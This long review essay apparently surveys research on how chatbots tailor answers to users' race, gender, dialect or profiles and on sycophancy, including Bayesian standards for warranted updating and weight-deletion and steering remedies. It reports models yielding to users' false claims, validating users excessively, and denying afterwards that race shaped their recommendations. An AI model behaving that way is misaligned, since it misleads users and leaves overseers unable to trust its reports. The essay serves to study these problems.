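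The football question belongs to a set of 1,650 questions whose answers may differ between Americans and Britons. GPT-4 added words such as "metro" or "tube" to the questions to suggest one country or the other. All seven models answered the two versions differently, and Jin and colleagues consider this kind of tailoring good for the user. But they measured only how similar the two answers were, so a model that told Americans "black and white" and Britons "brown" would have counted as adapting to both cultures.

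In the second case, the models wrote essays for 518 prompts from two English-language exams. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in African American English and in the English of someone still learning the language, and an automatic scorer graded the essays. Students would gain nothing from a worse essay, so a difference in quality would fail the utility test.

Jin and colleagues report such a difference only for Alpaca, an early open model. But by their stated significance threshold, six of the seven models show at least one, including GPT-4. The rewritten prompts are also crude. One learner's prompt begins "Do you agrees or disagrees with the folowng statment?", and the African American version of the same prompt drops the instruction to give specific reasons, so some of the differences may come from a change in the task.

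In the third case, which concerns misinformation, the user states a belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asks about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4 answered 88.7% of the questions correctly when the stated belief was true and about 7 percentage points fewer when it was false. The wrong answers may briefly please the user, but they mislead the user and anyone the user passes them on to. This case closely resembles sycophancy because the user states the belief, and the model has to infer only that a person who is wrong about one thing is likely to welcome errors about another.

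### Recommendations that follow race

Requests for advice on where to study or live are harder cases, because some users want their race taken into account and others don't. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent popular chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others used a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

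The researchers measured the average share of the user's own racial group in the places a model recommended. For example, if a model suggests three neighbourhoods that are 10%, 20% and 60% Black to a Black user, the average is 30%. Stating the user's race raised this figure sharply for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a racial group raised it less, though consistently, and dialect had little effect.

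The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. These are GPT-4o's results for Black users who asked about neighbourhoods.

| Situation | Average Black share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o said race had influenced it | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o said race had not influenced it | 15.9% |
| The request gave no sign of race | 12.5% |

If the denials were true, the middle figure should match the last one. The gap is only 3.4 points, but all the models showed significant gaps of this kind for users who weren't white. Users therefore can't rely on asking the model afterwards whether it tailored its answer.

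Kantharuban and colleagues think a model should use race when the user asks it to and otherwise make neutral assumptions. By that standard, the student who wrote "keep in mind, I am Black" has agreed to suggestions of historically Black universities, but the student who mentioned volunteering has not.

However, neutral assumptions suit some users better than others. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they stated their race, while other users had to state theirs to be recommended places where more people shared it. This is partly because colleges recommended without regard to race will have mostly white students wherever most students are white. The measure also assumes that users want to live or study among their own group, though many people care more about rent or a good chemistry department.

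Even tailoring that users had asked for could be poor. Llama 3.1 70B recommended so few neighbourhoods to Black users that only 7.8% of the Black residents of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago lived in them. When students stated their race, the models tended to tell Asian students about universities' strengths in science and technology, and Black students about their agricultural programmes. Although the students had consented to the use of their race, these descriptions seem unlikely to have helped them.

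### Hobbies that outweigh a user's own words

Models should give more weight to an attribute the user states than to one guessed from the user's hobbies, but they don't always. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. The simulated user chatted for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, and in some conversations stated an attribute first. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, and others fitted a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users.

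The researchers trained probes on the opening messages, with an extra category for "no information". When users hadn't stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when they mentioned neutral interests. As in the Rolls-Royce example, the probe may only have detected words such as "miso". But some answers changed too. After one such conversation, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a story about the user's culture full of Korean street food and K-pop.

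Stereotypes could also override what users had said about themselves. If a man talked about clothing design, for example, a model might start to represent him as a woman. In Llama, the probe read the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations whose topics clashed with the user's introduction. Asking the models directly revealed almost none of this, because their answers rarely named the stereotyped group.

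To correct the inference, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models along the probe's direction for the stated group. At the end of the conversation, the models then rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. But when the steering was too strong, the models answered with only the group's name.

When the user had not stated which group they belonged to, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead. The answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is likely because the probe learned the "no information" category from greetings that contained no cues, so adding its direction doesn't remove the effect of a cue such as miso soup. Developers may therefore find it easier to replace a wrong inference with a right one than to stop the model from inferring.

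### First-person fairness

Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns people a system assesses, such as job applicants. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) instead studies fairness towards the person using the chatbot. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, could replay the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different user names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of users' chats, usually because its memory feature had stored one.

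In their best-known example, the user writes "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Anthony, 95% of the answers were about engineering, but when it was Ashley, the answers split 48% to 52% between the two fields.

To score such differences, a language model compares two answers without knowing which name received which. It judges whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. The score for a prompt is

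*P(the pair fits the stereotype) − P(the pair fits its reverse)*

The subtraction removes differences due to chance. If both names got each subject half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would fit the reverse, so the score would be zero. For the actual prompt, if we assume that Ashley's answers are evenly divided and that every mismatched pair is harmful, the chance that she gets education and Anthony gets engineering is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the score is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45.

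Scores that high were rare. For GPT-4o mini, the average was a fraction of 1% in every area, from law to travel, and was highest for story requests. Eloundou and colleagues also found no significant difference in answer quality between women's and men's names or between racial groups. But a low average can hide a few high scores. If one prompt in a thousand scored 0.45 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.045%.

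GPT-4o rated the explanations given to users with women's names as simpler in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed closely with GPT-4o on gender stereotypes but only weakly on features such as simple language, so this small gap may not be real.

The larger limitation, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, is that swapping names can't detect bias that arises from differences in what women and men write about and how they write. The effect of phrasing that Van Koevering and Field found is one example.

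### Medical, factual and salary answers

Real conversations include these other differences. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a question to the end of each of the 8,011 conversations in PRISM. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. The researchers wrote them so that the answer shouldn't depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical symptoms. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered with yes, no or a salary.

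For some groups and kinds of question, the answers differed significantly on more than half of the questions. The models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor than younger users with the same symptoms. Both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit, although the question gave all the relevant details and eligibility didn't depend on gender. On factual questions about subjects such as climate change, both gave women more liberal answers than men and Black users more conservative answers than white users. They also recommended lower starting salaries to users who weren't white, but the largest gap was just over $400.

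These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues kept the questions on which each model was least certain, and the answers to those questions are the easiest to sway. With thousands of conversations, a tiny shift in the probability of "yes" can also be statistically significant.

The results also don't show that the way people talk caused the differences, although the paper's title suggests it did. Some users may have stated their identity, and the later study of topics in PRISM suggests that differences in subject matter could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the variation in factual answers is hard to defend. Whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, for example, doesn't depend on the user's age or earlier chats.

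### What users want and what they get

Users' wishes bear on both the utility test and the consent test. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans. 66% wanted a chatbot to tailor its answer to them when asked what to make for dinner, and 63% wanted this for a question about their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview. Only 21% wanted it for a request to write a short Python function.

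Far fewer participants wanted answers tailored to race or gender. Black participants wanted race taken into account on 16.7% of questions and white participants on 11.1%. Women wanted gender taken into account on 23.0% of questions and men on 19.9%.

In a second study, 800 people pasted 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the answers. Wang and colleagues report that the models tailored answers more than users wanted on most topics, but less than they wanted on dating apps and cuisines. ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to four.

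The researchers measure tailoring as the share of a user's recommendations that fall outside the five most popular ones. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same person could get different films on different days, and this would count as tailoring. The researchers also compare this share with the share of users who want tailoring, but the two needn't match even when every user is satisfied.

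The comparisons between groups are better evidence because they allow for random variation. Most showed no significant difference. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, which many users would expect. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and there were early signs that the cards it suggested to men had higher fees and the neighbourhoods had higher incomes. American law limits how advertisers can target housing and credit ads by gender, but it isn't clear how it applies to chatbots.

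Wang and colleagues also repeated Kantharuban and colleagues' method of adding "Keep in mind that I am", followed by a race, to the request. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of white users. In the field study, it recommended the film to one of 400 ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black. Tests with stated identities can therefore greatly overstate how often ordinary users receive stereotyped answers. These tests show what users get when they ask a model to keep their race in mind, which perhaps few people in the field study did.

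The survey also measured how much people worried about generic and stereotyped answers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Participants | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues describe a personalization double bind. If a Black woman turns tailoring on, the chatbot may stereotype her, which would be direct discrimination. If she turns it off, she gets answers suited to a typical user unlike her, which they describe as indirect discrimination. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Hirji, who describes choices in which people contribute to their own oppression whatever they do.

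The survey shows that people have both worries, but it doesn't show that both harms are equally common. In the field study, the chatbots' answers varied so little by race that generic answers seem to have been the more frequent problem. The conflict between the two worries is also greatest when a chatbot must tailor either all of its answers or none. A chatbot that considered a user's culture when suggesting dinner, but not when suggesting a career, would avoid part of that conflict.

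### Which inferences users accept

People may accept a useful answer but dislike what the model had to infer to produce it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and lists what a language model could infer from it. For example, the model might infer stress at work from a request to edit a sick-leave note. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves.

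The 18 participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. Much of the discomfort therefore came from not expecting what a model could infer.

Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these weren't useful for the system to know. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another, citing the political climate, objected to an accurate inference that touched on gender identity.

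Participants wanted to correct false inferences, such as a habit that the tool had deduced from a single request, and often wanted to limit who could use true ones. Their average comfort rating was 3.75 for use by the chatbot's own company, 2.58 for use by advertisers and 2.34 for use by outside services that act on the user's behalf.

The study had few participants. They were familiar with AI and willing to upload their histories, so they were probably more relaxed about such inferences than most users. They also judged inferences made by a research tool, not ones that ChatGPT had made or used. The study is therefore better evidence of why people object than of how many would.

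### Three rules for tailoring

A developer could let a model tailor its style but not its facts or the quality of its help. Under this rule, Ashley might get a friendlier list of projects than Anthony, but her name couldn't affect whether they involve circuits or finger paint. The model could offer both kinds to both users. The rule would also prohibit the differences that Kearney and colleagues found in answers about benefits and the climate.

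The rule fails for the iron question, where the user's sex changes the correct figure, and for the football question, where the user's country changes what the question means. An exception for attributes that change the right answer would fix this, but the developer would need a way to decide which attributes those are. The rule may also allow too much variation in style. A programmer who always gets the simplest explanation because she is a woman will learn less, even if everything she is told is true.

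Another rule is to use only what the user has disclosed. Ashley has disclosed her name but not her profession, so the model shouldn't use her name to guess what "ece" means. If she had mentioned teaching at a nursery, the model could suggest activities for small children. The rule fits Kantharuban and colleagues' view of consent, and it also works well for questions about iron. A user who states her sex and age gets the right figure, and a user who states neither gets the figures for both sexes.

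But a model that ignores weak cues can still make assumptions about the user. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to guess the attributes of people who asked questions such as what to know before a cruise. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The guesses tended towards white, urban, educated and well-off users, and usually men. The researchers prompted the models to guess, so the results don't show that models make the same assumptions in ordinary use. If they do, a rule against inference would leave users who disclose nothing with answers suited to someone else. The rule also needs to limit how models use the facts people disclose, since participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study objected to some uses of things they had typed themselves.

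The model could instead state its inference so that the user can correct it with a short reply. It might tell Ashley that it has taken "ece" to mean early childhood education and ask her to say if she meant engineering. The same approach works for the football example. Because the stated assumption is about the request rather than about Ashley, she can check it without knowing whether her name influenced the model, which the model might not report correctly anyway.

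Showing users what a model infers about them is harder. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT denied knowing the user's name in 39% of cases where the user had entered it in the settings. ChatGPT also kept a list of memories that users could inspect and edit, but 68% of participants didn't know it existed. Few people seem eager to manage such settings in advance. In *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, participants wrote instructions about when a chatbot should tailor its answers. Only 32 of 1,200 mentioned specifying this in the request itself, and 26 of those wanted tailoring by default with a way to opt out.

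Of the three rules, showing the inference works best when a request is ambiguous and the user knows what they meant. It does little for a woman who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify for a benefit, because she can't see that a man would have got a different answer. Preventing errors like this depends on the ban on tailoring facts.

AI companies write rules for their models' behaviour, and a rule about tailoring would belong there. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec covers factuality and style, among other default behaviours (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). The first rule also relies on the distinction between factuality and style, but that distinction alone doesn't settle cases like the football one, where the facts depend on what the user means.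 OpenAI revises the Spec continually, so any comparison with it holds only for a particular version. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the company's core objectives for its Claude models but notes that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a customer who buys one can't assume that the published rules describe it.

Guo and Wolfe introduce a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. Testing a rule about tailoring takes at least two conversations, in which users who appear to differ make the same request. If a model suggests nursery projects to Ashley, for example, its list may look reasonable until someone compares it with the list it gives Anthony.

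## Sycophancy and warranted changes of answer

A user's beliefs are attributes too, and like sex or race they should affect some answers and not others. Suppose the 30-year-old who asked about iron adds that she thinks she needs 8 milligrams a day. The right figure is still 18, but the chatbot could also explain that she may have read the figure for men. If she says instead that her doctor told her to take 27 milligrams, her belief is evidence of a pregnancy she hadn't mentioned, because 27 is the recommended amount in pregnancy. A chatbot that endorsed 8 milligrams because she seemed to want that answer would be sycophantic, which means giving a user's beliefs or wishes more weight than the evidence or good judgement supports.

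Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a shift in the answer towards the user, and a resulting loss of quality. Researchers can test for the first two by changing what the user says and comparing the answers, as they do when they study tailoring by demographic background. To test for the third, they need to know how far the answer should have shifted.

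### How far an opinion should move an answer

For factual questions, Bayes' rule gives a standard. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 90% sure of A, which is odds of 9 to 1. Someone then says the answer is B. The rule is

*new odds of A = old odds of A × P(they say B | A is true) / P(they say B | B is true)*

A model that is 90% sure the answer is A rather than B has odds of 9 to 1 for A. A user who is right 60% of the time says B in 40% of cases where A is true and in 60% of cases where B is true. If this user says B, the odds fall to 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6, so the model should be about 86% sure of A. If a source that is right 95% of the time says B, the odds should fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.47. The probability of A is then about 32%, and the model should switch to B.

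| What the model learns | Warranted confidence in A |
|---|---|
| A user who is right 60% of the time says B | 86% |
| A source that is right 90% of the time says B | 50% |
| A source that is right 95% of the time says B | 32% |
| A user hopes the answer is B | 90% |

The last row assumes that the user would hope for B whichever answer was true. Repeating a claim without a new argument also adds no evidence. A model that treated each repetition as a new opinion would abandon A after the 60% user said B six times.

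A warranted change can also make an answer worse. If the model had been only 55% sure of A, the same user's opinion should have lowered that to 45%, and the model should have switched to B even if A was correct. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore judge a change by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is right.

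The arithmetic is easy, but it requires an estimate of how reliable the user is, which a chatbot rarely has. Reliability also varies by subject. Someone who is right about chemistry 60% of the time is nearly always right about what she ate for breakfast.

### Comparing a model with its own beliefs

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid the need for a known right answer by testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. They ask the model how likely an outcome *X* is, and how likely some piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true and if it were false. From these they compute how likely the model should think *X* is after learning *E*:

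*R = P(E | X)·P(X) / ( P(E | X)·P(X) + P(E | not X)·P(not X) )*

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 70% chance of ending in a deal. It also gives one side a 60% chance of making a concession if there will be a deal and a 20% chance if there won't. After a concession, it should raise the chance of a deal to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.06), or 87.5%.

The researchers then ask for the model's actual estimate in three conditions: with the evidence alone, with a named third party's opinion added, and with the user's own opinion added ("I believe"). The difference between the last two shows how much extra weight the model gives an opinion because it is the user's. They measure shifts in log odds. The opinion of someone who is right 60% of the time warrants a shift of 0.41.

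GPT-4o mini's estimates moved by 0.32 when the opinion was a third party's and by only another 0.08 when it was the user's, for a total of 0.40. Llama 3.2 3B's estimates moved slightly away from a third party's opinion but 0.62 towards the user's. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made the two models look much more alike than they are.

*BASIL* measures coherence, so a model that is confidently wrong can still pass. The formula also has no term for the user's opinion. If the model's estimate is 87.5% and a user who is right 60% of the time predicts a deal, the estimate should rise to 91.3% under Bayes' rule, but *BASIL* would count that 3.8-point rise as error. The comparison with a third party avoids this problem but assumes that users and strangers are equally reliable, and users may well know more about their own negotiations.

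Sycophancy can reduce the measured error. If a model reacts too weakly to the concession and says 80%, a user who predicts a deal may push it to 87%, almost exactly the correct estimate. Atwell and colleagues call this "compensatory distortion" and found it in most models they tested. In GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion raised the error where the model had overreacted to the evidence and lowered it by about as much where the model had underreacted.

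They also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give more coherent estimates. In one version, the extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for third parties rose from about zero to 0.66. The model therefore treats users and third parties more alike partly because it now defers to third parties.

### Users, experts and lookup tools

In factual sycophancy, a model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. Shapira and colleagues see this as a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answers using new information in the conversation, and argue that it is mostly not about the user.

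One experiment used multiple-choice questions that two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed the claim to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. In another condition, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

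All of these could change the models' answers, but experts and reference works did so far more often than users did. Models followed a source more often when told it had been right 90% of the time than when told 50% or 20%. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. A user who only reported the tool's result swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. Trusting such reports makes sense if the user is honest, but it also lets anyone mislead the model easily.

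Models still gave the user's claims some extra weight. They followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance, which agrees with what Atwell and colleagues measured.

If sycophancy is a kind of updating, a model that resists users may also resist good information. To test this, the researchers made half of the set from questions that the models had got wrong, this time with someone suggesting the right answer.

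| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 does much better in the first column, but it also rejected at least 46% of the credible source's correct suggestions. Half of that source's suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected that many even if it adopted no wrong ones. Sonnet 5 erred the other way, accepting nearly everything from a credible source, right or wrong.

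Opus 5 may simply have been surer of its answers. A model that is 99% sure of A should still be 84% sure after a source that is right 95% of the time says B. To hold confidence fixed, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after measures against sycophancy, such as an instruction to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. The instructions mentioned only the user, but the models followed both users and credible sources less. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in two open models. They could still differ in size, so some measures may be worth using despite this side effect.

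### Answers the user will not see

Someone who flatters to gain approval has no reason to flatter people who won't see it. Shapira and colleagues therefore told the models in some conversations that the user would see the answer and might reply, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's wrong belief swayed the models by about the same amount in both conditions. The models had not overlooked the instructions, since they answered questions about who would see the output. To check that the models could also use this information, the researchers gave them a choice between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the response, so the better choice depended on the audience.

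This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please a particular reader, but weaker evidence about where the tendency came from. If people rated agreeable answers more highly during training, a model could have learned to agree whenever a user states a belief, without learning to check whether that user is still there. The answers were also single letters, which leave no room for flattery.

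### Removing 1,000 weights

The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Instead of activations, they edited weights, the fixed numbers a model learns in training. They collected 512 cases in which each model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or unsupported doubt, and estimated how much deleting each weight *w* would change the loss *ℓ*, which is higher when the model finds the sycophantic answer less likely:

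*predicted change = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w*

If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the predicted change from deleting the weight is +0.1, so deleting it should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million.

After the researchers deleted the weights they had selected, Llama gave in to the user on 38% of new questions, down from 57%, and Qwen on 29%, down from 51%. Deleting random weights of similar size had almost no effect. After the targeted deletion, the models did about as well as before on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when these pointed to the right answer, although the researchers had not used examples of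 such sources to choose the weights.

They then repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, so the overlap between the two behaviours was a little under half the overlap between two selections for sycophancy. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped by only about 1%.

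These results show that some weights contribute to both behaviours, but not that those weights are used to assess evidence. Most of the prompts named an option, and the weights might do something cruder, such as raising the probability of any option that someone has just endorsed. In Llama, deleting the weights had much less effect when the user or source only doubted the model's answer without naming another, which fits the cruder explanation. In Qwen, deleting them had a large effect in both cases.

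Qwen's responses to wishes are also hard to describe as updating on evidence, because a wish warrants no change of answer. When users wrote things like "I'd be pleased if you said" a certain option, Qwen deferred 74% of the time, more often than when they stated beliefs or doubts. Deleting the weights halved that rate, so they contribute to deference to wishes as well as to claims.

Whether the deletion harmed useful updating depends on how much updating was warranted. The table below converts Llama's average shift in log odds when someone asserted a wrong answer into a factor multiplying that answer's odds. The last column gives the warranted factor for a four-option question, assuming that the user is right 60% of the time, the source is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options.

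| Who asserts the answer | Before deletion | After deletion | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 270 | 38 | 4.5 |
| Credible source | 660 | 48 | 27 |

On these assumptions, the original model greatly overreacted to both the user and the source, and the deletion brought both reactions closer to the right size. But the model also lost some of its ability to tell the two apart. The source's factor should be six times the user's, but it was about 2.5 times the user's before the deletion and 1.3 times afterwards. The credible sources included textbooks and tools that may be right more than 90% of the time, so the warranted factor could be higher. Qwen's shifts were far larger throughout.

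Shared weights also don't rule out a remedy that reduces sycophancy without changing how the model responds to credible sources. More than half of the weights chosen for sycophancy were not chosen for credible sources. Even a shared component can receive different inputs from users and experts, as the competence component received different inputs from names and professions.

### What suppression costs, and a selective remedy

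Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether training can separate unwarranted changes of answer from warranted ones. Four open models each answered a question and then received a reply. If the answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, the reply contained a reference note supporting the right answer. They called giving up a right answer "unsupported yielding" and correcting a wrong one "rational updating".

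Before any training, three of the models yielded in 50% to 74% of cases on average, and the fourth, Qwen3 8B, yielded in 17%. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes after reading a note, but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as their own opinion. They discounted good evidence because it came from the user, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

Training models to withstand pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, this training cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure by 33 percentage points, but also cut the rate at which it corrected its answers by 49 to 54 points. Training the model to use evidence in mathematics problems raised its correction rate by 15 points and its rate of yielding by 12.

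Training a model to resist pressure did not always reduce corrections. On questions about obscure people and things, it cut Llama's yielding by 42 points and raised corrections by about 10. When the researchers trained for both goals together, they improved both in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Their classification depends on whether the model's first answer was right, so it counts some warranted changes as yielding, such as a switch by a model that was only 55% sure.

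The neurons and attention heads most involved in yielding to pressure overlapped heavily with those most involved in updating on evidence. The average changes that pressure and evidence made to the activations also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Ma and colleagues' selective remedy applies the same subtraction used to erase an attribute's direction, but to the steering direction. Suppose evidence moves activations along (1, 0) and pressure moves them along (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. Steering against (0.6, 0.8) would also push activations back along (1, 0) and weaken the response to evidence. Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 0.8), and steering against that reduces the effect of pressure without moving activations along the evidence direction.

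They tried 36 configurations on questions about common misconceptions. They counted a configuration as selective if it improved corrections without increasing yielding, whether or not the note came from the user. The subtraction raised the number of selective configurations from 5 to 10, but the gains were small. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best configuration reduced yielding by 4.4 points and raised corrections by 1.3. In Gemma 3 4B, the best configuration didn't use the subtraction. Since these results are the best of many attempts, they may overstate the gains a developer could expect on new questions.

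### Preference data, grading rubrics and user profiles

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and developers train models on those preferences. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested this and two other explanations in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They had a language model sort users' claims into categories such as valid, invalid, contested and based on values. They then counted agreement as sycophantic only if the claim called for correction or qualification.

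One study graded responses in three collections of human preferences. For each, it subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often large where the user was right, so some of this preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers. But the largest difference reported for Chatbot Arena, 23.4 points, was for invalid moral claims, such as a user's mistaken judgement about a conflict. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user made such a claim. The explanation therefore holds for some datasets and not others.

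Developers also use language models to grade answers during training. The researchers asked a model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoided correcting users even when the users were factually wrong. After training on rubrics that emphasised 20 such values, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than after training on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

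Personalization had the largest effect. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to invite undue agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

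A profile can be good evidence about what a user needs explained, or about claims that concern the user's own life, but it can't make an invalid claim valid. The study doesn't identify which details in the profiles caused the agreement, so a developer who wanted to keep the profiles' benefits wouldn't know which details to remove. The messages and profiles are also artificial, so the figures don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

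### When no single answer is correct

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels, relationships and other matters where there is no fact to which Bayes' rule could be applied. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call a response socially sycophantic if it excessively protects the user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. A model can do this by validating the user's feelings, hedging its advice or accepting a doubtful premise.

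Cheng and colleagues found that eight models, now old, validated the user's emotions in 76% of their responses to requests for personal advice, while humans did so in 22%. The models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time and humans 60%. These models were more accommodating than the people in the comparison, but the gaps don't measure how much too accommodating the models were, since the human answers may have been too cold. Cheng and colleagues say they don't treat the human answers as the correct ones.

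Another test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the top comment blamed the writer, the models still sided with the writer in 42% of cases. GPT-4o praised the good intentions of someone who had left bags of rubbish hanging in a tree because a park had no bins. The forum's verdict is a better standard than none, but it reflects the views of one online community.

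*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) uses a test that doesn't rely on the crowd's judgment. The test presents the same conflict once from each side and counts a model as morally sycophantic if it tells each writer they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82% of conflicts through the developer programming interface, but in only 43% through the consumer app. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app. Most studies use the developer interface, so their figures may differ greatly from what the public experiences.

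However, clearing both sides isn't always inconsistent. In one of the paper's examples, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A sensible friend might tell each of them that they had done nothing terrible. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, in effect guilty or not guilty, and could not explain that neither person was much to blame.

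Validation can be ordinary kindness, as Klem and Peters acknowledge, and it is a poor guide to other forms of flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that validation scores identified excessive praise no better than chance (AUC 0.48). Whether praise is excessive depends on what the work deserves. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) adds that researchers derived the usual categories of sycophancy from theory without checking whether people perceive them as distinct.

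Factual and social sycophancy may also have different causes inside a model. Deleting Shapira and colleagues' 1,000 weights made the models much less likely to accept false claims but did not consistently reduce social sycophancy. In Llama, validation of users fell from 88% to 83% on one set of questions and rose from 88% to 90% on another.

Another way to judge social sycophancy is by its effect on people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249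 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that chatbot users would end up further apart.

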